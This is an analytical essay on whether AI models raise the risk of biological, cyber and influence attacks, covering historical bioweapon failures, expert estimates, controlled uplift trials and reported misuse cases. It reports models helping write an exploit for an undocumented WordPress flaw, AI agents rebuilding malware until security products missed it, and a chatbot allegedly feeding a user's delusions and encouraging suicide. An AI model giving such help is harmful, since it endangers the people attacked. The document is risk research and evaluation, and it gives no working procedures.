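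In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes how a Soviet institute sent its anthrax weapon to a factory in Kazakhstan for production. The factory had professional staff, state funding, detailed protocols and samples, and it had no need to hide from the police, but it took five years to produce the weapon. The original scientists had to come and work alongside the staff, and adapting the method to the new site still required three years of further testing.

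Students have had similar trouble with harmless projects. Jefferson and colleagues cite studies of teams in iGEM, an international competition in which undergraduates engineer organisms with help from senior academics. One student planned to combine computer modelling with laboratory work, but gave up the laboratory part after a few weeks because the project was too short to learn even the basics.

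Organisation is a further obstacle. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that no individual has all the knowledge a weapon requires, so a programme has to bring several kinds of expert together and let them learn from each other's mistakes. Secret programmes instead keep people apart to avoid detection, and they often begin with little relevant expertise. Aum's programme fits this description closely.

Her Soviet example is less useful for judging small attacks. A state that wants a reliable weapon in large quantities must meet standards a terrorist might not care about, and whoever sent the anthrax letters did not need a factory. Some researchers doubt that tacit knowledge is as distinct as the term implies. Jasper Götting of the biosecurity organisation SecureBio suggested to Transformer that people may call knowledge tacit only because nobody can remember so many scattered facts without years of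 experience. If he is right, a system that can hold all those facts might supply much of that knowledge. Physical dexterity would remain a separate problem, and Olvera stresses in *Tacit Knowledge* that laboratory work depends heavily on muscle memory and hands-on mentoring.

The other main explanation is about motive. Olvera argues in *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* that biological weapons are rare partly because they are bad weapons. An attacker cannot aim a virus or control when it spreads, and vaccinating one's own side in advance would give the plan away. For almost any practical goal, a bomb, a gun, a chemical weapon or a cyberattack is cheaper, faster and more predictable. The biosecurity professionals she interviewed think people who want to cause harm weigh these drawbacks much as armies do.

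This reasoning works well for attackers who want territory, revenge on a particular enemy or political concessions. It doesn't work for the remaining apocalyptic attackers, because an indiscriminate weapon suits someone who wants everyone dead. Jefferson and colleagues describe all three confirmed attempts as small-scale events aimed at panic and disruption. That description fits the Oregon attack and perhaps the letters, but it conflicts with Bleek's account of Aum, whose leaders wanted to hasten the end of the world.

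### How many people could have done it

The record of past attacks can show that capable people lack the motive only if many people have been capable of attacking. Batalis makes this argument in Transformer, which notes that American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedicine a year, while attacks remain extremely rare. But a doctorate does not guarantee the relevant skills, and two experts Olvera consulted disagree enormously about how many Americans have the skills and resources to misuse a virus's genome.

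Matt Sharkey of RAND began with about 100,000 academic biologists and doctoral students. He estimated that 6,000 to 10,000 of them had the necessary technique, equipment and ability to work out a method independently. Counting the private sector could multiply that by 1.5 to 3, giving at most 30,000 people. Montague, who proposed the model with one very hard step, began with a broader group of 400,000 to 700,000 people and ended with 40 to 70, so Sharkey's highest figure is more than 400 times Montague's. They disagreed mainly about how hard one stage of the work is and whether colleagues would notice a long, unauthorised project.

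What the decades without an attack imply about reluctance depends on which of the two estimates is right. If 30,000 people could have attacked and none did, capable people must be very reluctant to do so. But the lack of attacks is almost no evidence of reluctance if only 70 people were capable. Even if one capable person in a thousand wanted to cause a catastrophe, the expected number of such people would be 0.07 among the 70, compared with 30 among the 30,000.

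If Sharkey's figures are right, a tool that made another 30,000 trained biologists capable of an attack might add little danger, because people like them have already shown restraint. If Montague's are right, the same tool would increase the number of capable people several hundredfold, and the past would offer little evidence about how they would behave. Experts who are sceptical about today's danger because so few people have the skill therefore have more reason than others to worry about a tool that actually supplied it.

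### Two readings of the same failures

Sceptics regard Aum as close to a best case for terrorists. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, notes that the cult failed to make a biological weapon capable of mass killing despite its impressive resources, dedicated people and strong motivation. He concludes that such weapons may be far harder to make than many people claim. Bleek's point about later stages strengthens this reading, because if the cult would have failed at several steps in the risk chain, help with any one of them would not have changed the outcome.

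The sceptics can also point to the modest results of the chemical attacks. After years of work, Aum killed 14 people on the Tokyo subway, only one more than a lone gunman killed at Fort Hood. Someone who wants to kill a dozen people therefore has little reason to use the cult's methods.

Many of Aum's mistakes were avoidable, which supports the opposite reading. The cult put a virologist in charge of bacteria and kept producing material that showed no sign of working. A competent bacteriologist with enough authority could have told the leaders that they were wasting their time. The anthrax letters suggest that one person can have the skill that Aum lacked. Unlike Aum, the sender apparently didn't intend to kill on a mass scale, but neither case shows that an attacker couldn't have both the skill and that intent.

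Aum's persistence is also worrying. It kept going through accidents, failed releases and the dismantling of its facilities, and eventually succeeded with sarin. Danzig and colleagues conclude that such failures may be "less a source of comfort than a warning". Danzig has compared the danger from cults to Russian roulette, because one bizarre scheme after another fails until one succeeds.

The second reading is more convincing about missing knowledge than about organisation. With good advice, Aum's scientists might have learned that their strains were harmless. The advice would have done less to stop them from lying to Asahara, and nothing to stop them from dismantling their laboratories out of fear of the police. A lone attacker has no superior to deceive and is harder for police to find, but has no team. Finding out how much an AI model can make up for missing colleagues requires experiments,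 since no historical attacker had such a model.

Most of this debate also depends on a single unusual group. Bleek warns against generalising from it, and Danzig and colleagues found large gaps in what anyone could establish about it, even years later and with the participants willing to talk. The case does not show whether a somewhat better-run cult would have failed in the same way or killed thousands.

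### Which attackers become known

Case collections overrepresent people who were easy to catch. Suppose there are 100 plots, 90 of them inept and 10 competent, and police stop 90 percent of the inept plots but only 30 percent of the competent ones. They catch 81 inept groups and three competent ones, so under 4 percent of the groups in a study of the arrests would be competent. Of the 16 plots that police miss, seven are competent, or 44 percent. A reader of Mueller's casebook could therefore describe its plotters accurately and still underestimate the ones who were never caught.

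Competent plotters whom nobody catches eventually attack, unless they change their minds, and a catastrophe is impossible to hide. The United States has had no attack on the scale of 9/11 since 2001, which is evidence that few groups had both the ability and the will to carry one out. It is weaker evidence about people who are still preparing, or who had the ability and were waiting for a reason. Kaczynski stayed free for 17 years even while he was sending bombs, and investigators took about six years to trace the anthrax letters to Ivins's laboratory.

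Failed attempts can go unnoticed too. The authorities did not realise that Aum had carried out biological attacks in 1990, because nobody fell ill. If other groups have also failed unnoticed, more people have tried than are on record, and their average chance of success was lower. These corrections don't change the number of past successes, but they can change estimates of future ones. If a new tool gave every attempt a one in a hundred chance of success, ten attempts would produce 0.1 expected successes and a hundred would produce one.

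## Controlled trials of what AI adds to novices and experts

In a controlled trial of uplift, researchers give similar people the same tasks, let only some of them use AI, and compare the results. The largest such trial in a biology laboratory found little difference between the groups, but a study in which people worked on biology problems on a computer found a large difference.

### Novices in a laboratory

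*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, reports a trial by Active Site, a non-profit organisation that tests what AI can do in biology. Active Site recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of practical experience with the main techniques. It randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could use any current model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the filters that normally screen for dangerous requests.

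From 26 June to 22 August 2025, both groups had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. Staff gave them goals and safety training but no instructions. The tasks represented the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence, but used a harmless virus that researchers use in gene therapy. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group had produced them.

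Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed all three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 percent). If AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to AI would occur by chance about three times in four (P = 0.759).

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Active Site had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the observed rates, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). The result is therefore good evidence against a very large effect but weak evidence against a doubling of the odds.

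The trial showed signs of a smaller benefit. In the AI group, 69 percent completed the cell task, compared with 55 percent of the internet group, and they finished about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate at 21 of them. After the trial, the researchers combined all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval of 0.74 to 2.62. AI probably helped, but the data are also consistent with it having no effect or slightly reducing success.

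That estimate is a useful check on calculations that multiply uplift along a risk chain. The same statistical model estimates a gain of only 1.32-fold (0.69 to 2.35) for the three core tasks together, whereas a 1.42-fold gain at each of three independent steps would make completing all three 2.9 times as likely. The combined gain may be smaller because AI helped less with some tasks than others, or because the people able enough to finish needed it less.

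The result surprised most forecasters. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people before the results were known (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The median forecast was that 12 percent would succeed with the internet alone and 27 percent with AI. The virologists were furthest off, with medians of 30 and 40 percent. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, came closest with 8 and 16 percent.

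The internet group's result also matters, though most of the discussion has been about the difference between the groups. Five beginners in the internet group completed the core tasks in eight weeks without any AI. Before the trial, experts had disagreed widely about what novices could do. The beginners had a laboratory, supplies and simplified tasks, so this is far from a complete attack.

### Novices at a computer

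*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments on eight sets of difficult problems. Ten participants without a science background answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between working with and without AI. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, mostly did one long task each, with or without AI. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

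With AI, the novices' accuracy rose about three and a half times, from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent, so they still got most of the problems wrong. Their odds of answering correctly were 4.16 times as high with AI (95 percent interval 2.63 to 6.87).

Novices with AI nevertheless beat experts on three of the four question sets for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about laboratory problems, novices with AI averaged 28 percent, experts 22 percent and novices without AI 5 percent. The experts could use the internet but not AI, and had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so their scores may be well below what they could achieve in a day.

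On many of the tests, AI models working alone did better than novices using them. On one set of molecular biology questions, the models scored 49 percent and the novices with AI scored 25 percent. Many of the novices would have done better by copying the model's answer.

AI gave no advantage on one long virology task, where novices scored 58 percent without it and 53 percent with it. Zhang and colleagues had given both groups the key scientific paper, which they suspect changed the task from finding information to interpreting it. If so, much of the uplift elsewhere may have come from finding the right information. But this was only one task, and some participants had incomplete instructions.

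### Why both results can be right

The two studies used models from the same period, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so weaker models can't explain the smaller effect in the laboratory. The more likely explanation is that the two groups of participants needed different kinds of help.

The writer of a test question has already done much of an expert's work by identifying the problem, describing it in the correct technical terms and making sure it has an answer. In the laboratory, participants had to notice that something was wrong, work out what to ask and then carry out the advice by hand. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe.

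Mistakes also matter more in a laboratory, where a wrong ingredient can waste days of work, than in a test, where a wrong answer loses one mark. Active Site's participants got good step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but for the DNA task the models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials, and a beginner can't easily tell good advice from bad. The AI group submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but the two groups' requests were correct about equally often.

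Other evidence fits this explanation. In a study described in the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for recovering a virus (interval 2.8 to 7.9), close to the figure from Zhang and colleagues. A September 2026 review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, also suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work.

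The institute rates novices' laboratory abilities more highly than Hong and colleagues do. It reports that novices with AI could succeed at hard laboratory tasks in its internal studies, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. But it gives no success rates, and persistent people may both use the model more and do better even without its help. In Active Site's trial, heavier use of AI did not predict success with the cell task.

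### Tests with trained scientists

Trials with experts are smaller and mostly test only written plans. In OpenAI's early exercise, which Walsh used for his estimate of expected deaths, AI raised accuracy by 0.88 points out of 10 among people with biology doctorates and by 0.25 among students, but neither gain was statistically significant. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) listed a trial for only one of seven AI companies, Anthropic, which had compared groups of eight to ten people.

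Anthropic described several more tests in its June 2026 system card (the safety report published with a new model) for Claude Mythos 5. In one, ten chemists with doctorates worked on weapon plans, seven with the model and three with only the internet. Anthropic reported significant uplift from the model, and the participants mostly rated its help as moderate. The comparison group had only three people, so one unusually weak or strong chemist could change the result considerably. In another test, five teams planned a biological catastrophe, and every plan had critical gaps.

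In one defensive exercise, six biologists with doctorates each teamed up with an expert in using AI. Each team designed a way to protect rice from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease. Two of the three teams without such a specialist beat all three teams that had one. The teams had 16 hours to produce plans that graders estimated would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

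Every team had the model, so the exercise tested whether AI closes the gap between generalists and specialists, not how much it helps either group. The figure for time saved is the graders' estimate. With only six teams, generalists would take the top two places one time in five even if specialist knowledge made no difference.

In September 2026, Anthropic reported a similar exercise with Claude Mythos 5.1, and this time the two specialist teams scored slightly higher than the three generalist teams. The graders could not reliably tell which plans came from specialists. Together, the exercises suggest that the model removes most of the specialists' advantage in writing plans, at least for people with a doctorate in biology, but they don't show that it would do the same for an undergraduate.

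Expertise still helped people use the models. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 gave more useful scientific help to users who knew more science. With Mythos 5.1, users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried them forward. The errors included quantities wrong by a factor of ten or more and figures the model had guessed. Experts also disagreed widely about the same model. Two chemists rated its help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, and a third gave it zero.

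Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial like Active Site's that tests trained biologists. One of that trial's co-authors, writing for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, says such trials are harder because expert teams are difficult to recruit, success is difficult to define when the task is new research, and the work needs closer oversight. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, about as much as developing a major set of biology test questions, so the co-author considers a shortage of skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money.

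### Skill levels in cybersecurity

Researchers can test hacking more realistically than biology, because a practice network behaves much like a real one. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial for the UK AI Security Institute. The trial ran from September 2025 to January 2026 and gave 157 people three simulated attacks to complete. Half of the participants worked with AI models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

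AI's effect on completing a whole attack was mostly too small to distinguish from chance. Almost nobody finished the harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest one, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among participants with technical backgrounds. The model refused at least one request from half of the participants who had AI, which probably reduced the measured effect.

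Novices gained most on the first questions of each attack. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, because the AI gave people the basic skills or the motivation to continue. Active Site's participants also got further with AI but did not finish more often. In both fields, AI may therefore increase the number of people who make a serious attempt before it noticeably increases the number who succeed.

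A hacking competition showed the opposite pattern. In *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026), Mitchell reports results published by the training company Hack The Box for 1,078 teams, 120 of which used AI agents (systems that carry out many steps by themselves). The best teams completed up to 4.1 times as many tasks with AI, while less skilled teams did worse with it. The company does not seem to have assigned teams at random, so those that used agents may have differed in other ways. The randomised trial is better evidence of AI's effect, but the difference it found between skill levels was also uncertain.

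### How quickly the results age

Four new leading models came out while Active Site's trial was running, according to METR. When Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, the models they had tested were at least six months old. On the Virology Capabilities Test, Mythos 5 scored 56 percent by itself, twice the average for the novices who used AI in Zhang and colleagues' study. Anthropic said in August 2026 that Claude Fable 5, the general-use version of Mythos 5, could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and give a malicious user "significant uplift".

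The change in cybersecurity was faster still. RAND published the trial by Aguirre and colleagues on 28 May 2026. Four weeks later, it published a follow-up by some of the same researchers, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026). They found that AI models from April 2026 made offensive hacking much more widely available than 2025 models had, even to people without special expertise. They compared AI agents with humans and did not repeat the trial with new volunteers, but their result means the earlier trial no longer describes what a novice can do.

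Laboratory skills may not have changed as fast, because software agents can't handle cells or liquids for a novice. After learning Active Site's results, forecasters expected only 7 percent of novices with AI to succeed in a repeat of the trial in 2026, and 11 percent in 2030. But AI models have often beaten forecasters' expectations on tests, and only another trial could show whether that progress carries over to laboratory work. A METR author recommends running one about every six months.

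### Whether to watch novices or experts

Much of the policy discussion concerns novices. OpenAI, for example, defines its "High" level of biological risk by whether a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. A critic of the Active Site trial argued in an online exchange in 2026 that novices are the wrong group to watch, because experts know what to ask and can recognise a bad answer, so they will benefit from a better model first. The critic added that if companies wait until novices succeed in a trial, people with partial training may already have had dangerous help for years, and pointed out that Aum Shinrikyo had scientists among its members and that the alleged anthrax mailer had scientific training.

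The reply was that novices are more numerous, by 1,500 to one in the simple two-class model. An example using the S-shaped curve from Sandberg and Nelson's model shows that both arguments can be correct. On that curve, help makes the most difference to people whose chance of success is near one half. Suppose an AI model moves everyone the same distance up the curve on a difficult task.

| Person | Chance without AI | Chance with AI | Gain in percentage points | Ratio |
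|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 0.03% | 0.25% | 0.2 | 7.4 |
| Trained biologist | 27% | 73% | 46 | 2.7 |
| Leading specialist | 95% | 99% | 4 | 1.04 |

A small trial with trained biologists would easily detect this uplift and, in this example, would give earlier warning than a trial with novices. A trial with 77 novices in each group would most likely have no successes in either, and its organisers might conclude that AI does not help novices. Yet if there are 1,500 novices for each trained biologist, and each person is equally likely to attempt an attack, the novices' gain adds about seven times as many successful attacks as the biologists' gain.

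On an easier task, a small increase in ability greatly raises novices' chance of success, while experts have little left to gain. This could explain why novices seemed to gain more on the easiest attack in the RAND trial, and why hardly anyone finished the harder ones. It also means that no single trial can show whether novices or experts gain more from AI in general, because the answer depends on the difficulty of the task.

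The amount of warning that experts would provide depends on whether users still need skill. A person who can judge advice has a lasting advantage if a model only gives advice, but that advantage could disappear quickly if an agent does the work itself, as seems to have happened with some hacking tasks in early 2026. In biology, the advantage is more likely to disappear quickly in design and planning than in laboratory work.

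### Comparing each expert with themselves

Experts are harder to compare than novices because their abilities vary more. One may have three years of experience with cells and another twenty years with viruses. If a trial has only a few experts, random assignment could easily put the best ones in the same group, and their skill would look like an effect of AI.

The critic proposed a crossover design to solve this problem:

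1. Group the experts by qualifications and years of experience.
2. Give each expert two different tasks of similar difficulty.
3. Have half of them do the first task with only the internet and the second with AI, and the other half the reverse.
4. Calculate the difference between each person's two results, and average the differences.

A person's general ability affects both results, so it cancels out of the difference. The saving depends on the correlation ρ between one person's results on two such tasks. To reach the same precision, a crossover trial needs this fraction of the participants in an ordinary trial with two separate groups:

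*(1 − ρ) ÷ 2*

If ρ is 0.8, a crossover trial with 15 experts is as precise as an ordinary trial with 150. Zhang and colleagues used a simpler version of the crossover design, in which their ten participants without a science background alternated between working with and without AI.

The design assumes that the first task doesn't affect the second. An expert who learns a method from AI in the first task can't forget it before the second, which would make the internet look more useful than it is. Swapping the order for half the participants balances out general practice and tiredness, but doesn't fully correct for that kind of learning. The tasks must also be equally hard, which is difficult to arrange for long laboratory projects. Someone else in the exchange replied that random assignment would be enough with about 100 experts. That would avoid the problem of learning between tasks, but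 recruiting that many experts would be difficult.

### What volunteers cannot reveal

Trials with volunteers can't measure intent, and uplift might affect intent, because people who would once have dismissed a plan may be drawn to it if it seems possible. No ethical experiment could test that directly.

Persistence is nearly as hard to measure. Active Site's participants had eight weeks and unlimited attempts, but they could not study the tasks outside the sessions. They received hourly pay and a bonus for completing the study, yet 25 of the 153 left early or missed too many sessions. The trial could understate what a committed attacker would achieve, because that person might work for a year and become much better at using AI. It could also overstate what a typical would-be attacker would do, because most people might give up without pay, a schedule and a working laboratory.

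Trials also simplify the attacker's situation. Active Site provided the equipment and materials, and participants did not have to combine the separate tasks into one project. They also could not ask other people for help, online or in person, as a real attacker might. That help would probably raise both groups' success rates and could make AI either less necessary or more useful. The critic therefore suggested letting both groups use every realistic resource, with AI access as the only difference.

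None of these trials measured damage. Active Site's participants succeeded by producing a harmless virus, and the graders in Anthropic's exercises scored written plans. Anthropic acknowledges that it could not test in practice whether Mythos 5's biological designs would work. Analysts therefore have to estimate the damage from each successful attack separately, and that estimate could change the expected harm far more than whether the uplift is 1.4-fold or fourfold.

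## Recorded misuse of AI and the losses it causes

Evidence of how people use AI maliciously comes from crime statistics, the accounts that AI companies ban, and investigations of individual attacks.

### Online fraud

People reported $20.877 billion in losses to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2025, 26 percent more than the year before, according to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026). Fraud made up 85 percent of the total. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* reports 1,008,597 complaints, which makes the average loss about $20,700. Investment scams produced only 7 percent of the complaints but 41 percent of the losses.

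The FBI also counted AI-related complaints separately for the first time. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) reports that victims lost $893 million in the 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI. These made up about 2 percent of all complaints and 4 percent of all losses. Most of the money, $632 million, went to investment scams, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*.

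SecureWorld calls the $893 million a floor, and the FBI accepts that it may be too low. Many victims can't tell whether a person or a model wrote the messages that fooled them. The figure is a floor for losses to fraud that involved AI, but not for losses that AI caused, because some of these victims would have fallen for a message written by hand. The average loss was about $40,000 in AI-related complaints and $39,000 in all online fraud, which is no evidence that AI makes each fraud costlier. AI may make frauds more numerous, but a yearly count can't separate that effect from other causes of growth.

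Reported losses are also only part of the total. TechSpot's *Online fraud is a $150 billion nightmare for Americans* (2026) gives an estimate that implies victims report only about 12 percent of their fraud losses. Fortune's *'What a fool I was'* (2026), an Associated Press story, cites estimates of more than $500 billion a year. These estimates differ too much to establish the true total, but the official figure is probably several times too low.

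Even the official total is much larger than the biggest single thefts.

| Loss | Amount | Compared with the FBI total |
|---|---|---|
| All losses reported to the FBI, 2025 | $20.9 billion | 100% |
| Investment scams, 2025 | $8.6 billion | 41% |
| Binance theft, October 2026 | $6.3 billion affected, about $3 billion of it later frozen | 30% |
| Bybit theft, 2025 | $1.5 billion | 7% |
| Complaints mentioning AI, 2025 | $893 million | 4% |

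The Binance theft, before any recovery, was worth less than four months of the losses reported to the FBI. This comparison overstates the relative size of the single incidents, because those exchanges have customers all over the world and the FBI receives reports mainly from Americans. Together, the many small crimes have therefore clearly caused greater financial losses than the worst single one so far. The same was true in the year of NotPetya if unreported fraud was close to today's level.

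One organised group can defraud thousands of people, so the recorded losses don't show that weak attackers took most of the money. Digital Watch's *AI misuse exposed as OpenAI details global disinformation and scam networks* describes a romance scam, run from Cambodia, that used a fake dating agency to target young men in Indonesia. Its operators wrote some prompts by hand and used automated chatbots to keep other conversations going. Each victim's loss counts towards aggregate harm, but the operation had staff and a division of labour. The FBI counts victims' complaints, so its statistics are a poor guide to the number or skill of offenders.

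### A lone activist and a state-linked group

AI companies know more about offenders' skill because they can see what offenders asked a model to do. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The most common use, found in 67.3 percent of the accounts, was making attack tools such as malware, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026).

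Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes cases from December 2025 to August 2026. In one, a single French-speaking activist used Anthropic's model Claude against European political parties, media outlets and think tanks. Anthropic tracked 42 targets and found that the activist had broken into at least 14. Claude helped write code that exploited a previously undocumented flaw in the website software WordPress. The activist took about 140,000 records, some including people's political opinions, from a campaign-management platform. The activist then built a search engine, loaded it with tens of millions of rows of stolen and leaked data, and put it on the dark web so that visitors could search by name for people linked to the targeted movement.

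In another case, a Russian espionage group targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Anthropic's attribution fits public reports that link the group to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking operation with ties to the Russian state. AI agents checked whether security products could detect the group's malware, and rebuilt the malware until it went undetected. The group copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components, stole the software for a drone's vision system, and took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency.

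The activist and the spies carried out about the same number of break-ins. Anthropic concludes that intent now distinguishes states from other attackers more than sophistication does, but the cases support a weaker claim. Anthropic judged that such campaigns would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier, though it had no comparison group, and nobody knows what this activist could have done without Claude. The activist also built a custom tool to find and test stolen credentials, which suggests more than a beginner's ability.

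The same doubt applies to a Chinese-speaking group that targeted roughly fifty organisations. Two of its members were undergraduates, and one workflow found more than a dozen possible new security flaws in a month. But the students were studying computing, and one had interned at a security company. So far the best-documented cases mostly involve moderately skilled people whom AI made far more productive, and few involve complete novices.

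The number of break-ins is also a crude measure of harm. The theft of military technology and diplomatic mail may matter much more to a country at war than a larger number of hacked websites, although the activist's search engine could expose thousands of private people to harassment. Nobody has estimated either harm in dollars or in any other unit that would allow a comparison with fraud.

None of the operations depended on an entirely new technique. In Anthropic's view, AI reduced the skill and labour that each campaign required but left the potential payoff "largely unchanged", so targets once too small to bother with became worthwhile. Of the four factors of expected harm, the number of attempts rises while the damage per success stays about the same, which increases total harm without making any single attack catastrophic.

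Theft through a shared supplier is an exception. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing data and demanding payment, broke into companies that provide software to other businesses. In one intrusion, they took data from thousands of the supplier's customers. If AI makes such break-ins easier, the damage per success could rise as well, even for attackers using ordinary methods. The cases also involved Anthropic's less powerful models, and Anthropic found no misuse of Claude Fable or the Mythos class apart from one attempt to copy a model's abilities.

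### Influence campaigns

Most deceptive political campaigns that use AI-generated text have reached few people, although such campaigns were expected to be an obvious use for it. The research company Graphika found in *Cheap Tricks* that AI-enabled campaigns had produced a lot of low-quality material and attracted little real engagement. Anthropic describes a French advertising agency that used Claude to publish at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on some 70 fake news sites, and used hundreds of fake accounts to promote them. Anthropic found little sign of a real audience.

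On 8 October 2026, OpenAI reported on an Iranian campaign and a Russian one that had more impact than most. It rated the Iranian campaign 4 and the Russian one 5 on an impact scale from 1 to 6, on which few campaigns score above 2 (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*).

The Russian operators ran a supposed research centre in Latin America whose local employees apparently didn't know whom they worked for. The operators used ChatGPT to write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. In one fake recording, an employee of the state water company said that the Bolivian government was about to cut off water to La Paz, and the government had to deny it. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used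 ChatGPT*, reports that one outlet had almost 2 million Facebook followers, though the operators' social media comments attracted few likes or replies.

Each operation reached its audience through an institution that people already listened to or one that the operators had spent time and money building. The volume of AI text doesn't explain the difference in reach. The Russian centre mostly published original work by its human staff, and OpenAI thought both campaigns closely resembled complex operations from before AI. A Russian operation in the Central African Republic that Anthropic disrupted reached listeners because it had a radio station. It is now much easier for a lone propagandist to produce as much material as a state than to distribute it as widely.

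These ratings measure how far a message spread, not whether it changed anyone's beliefs or votes. Fact-checks and official denials raised the Russian campaign's score. They are evidence that officials noticed a story, but they may also have stopped people from believing it.

### Violence by individuals

Disturbed people without special training, the kind Dario Amodei worries about, have used chatbots while planning attacks. In April 2026, the magazine Mother Jones examined several cases.

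In June 2025, OpenAI's automated review flagged a ChatGPT user who was describing gun violence. Staff debated whether to tell the police, but company leaders decided the case did not meet their threshold of a "credible and imminent" risk. OpenAI banned the account. In February 2026 the user, an 18-year-old, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI then discovered that the user had a second account. It told the Canadian government that it had loosened its criteria for referring cases and would now report the first account to the police.

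In April 2025, an attacker killed two people and injured six at Florida State University. About three minutes before the shooting began, the attacker had allegedly asked ChatGPT how to make a shotgun ready to fire. OpenAI said it identified the account after learning of the attack, gave the information to law enforcement and cooperated with the authorities. A military veteran who blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025 had asked ChatGPT about explosives and how to avoid surveillance. OpenAI said the chatbot had given him publicly available information and warned against illegal acts. In Finland, a boy who stabbed three girls at his school had used ChatGPT for nearly four months to prepare. OpenAI has not commented publicly on that case.

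A lawsuit alleges that Google's Gemini sent a Florida man on delusional missions and then encouraged his suicide. On one mission, according to the lawsuit, he was armed and close to carrying out a mass-casualty attack near Miami's airport. Google said that its safeguards generally perform well but that AI models are not perfect.

It is uncertain whether the chatbots increased the harm. Guns and knives are easy to use, and people committed such attacks long before AI. The Tumbler Ridge chat logs are not public, and the attacker had already had contact with the police and psychiatric services. The advice in the Florida case was simple enough that a video would probably have been just as useful, though the attacker did get it when it was needed.

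Chatbots may have a larger effect on intent. Threat assessment specialists, who try to identify people at risk of becoming violent, told Mother Jones that technical answers can make an insecure person feel powerful, and that long, agreeable conversations can reinforce a delusion. One had seen such effects in about half a dozen recent cases. If they are right, chatbots can increase the number of attackers as well as their ability. But the specialists see only people who alarm somebody, not the angry users who calm down after talking to a chatbot, so their cases can't show the net effect.

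None of the attacks needed rare skill, and none killed on the scale that Amodei fears. But the Finnish boy planned with an AI model for months, which weakens the reassuring assumption that such attackers lack the patience to do so. Mass killing with a pathogen would still require far more physical work than a stabbing.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

On 21 October 2026 the PHP Foundation released emergency fixes for two critical flaws in PHP that researchers had found with AI. PHP is a programming language that runs much of the web, so a working attack could in principle have let criminals take over an enormous number of websites at once.

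*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the first attempts came on 17 October, four days before the fixes were released, and that mass activity followed soon after the release. The internet company Cloudflare counted millions of attempts. Yet German, Dutch and Japanese officials had seen none succeed by 22 October, according to *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026). The BSI is Germany's cybersecurity agency.

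A few days later attackers did break into honeypots, decoy computers that researchers set up to attract them. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported that mass attacks had not yet appeared. The security practitioner Adrian Sanabria had seen no evidence of real breaches and thought none of the public attack programs worked. Two security firms, Calif and Trail of Bits, apparently had working ones but kept them private.

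This case closely resembles a risk chain with one hard step. Millions of attempts achieved almost nothing because the people making them had no working method, and the firms that had one did not intend to cause harm. If someone had published a reliable program, everyone already scanning for vulnerable sites could have used it, which would have removed the hard step for all of them at once. Sanabria warned that defenders had been lucky only "so far".

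Millions of failures don't prove that the chance of success is tiny, because the attempts weren't independent. If a million people run the same broken program, they provide about as much information as one person running it once.

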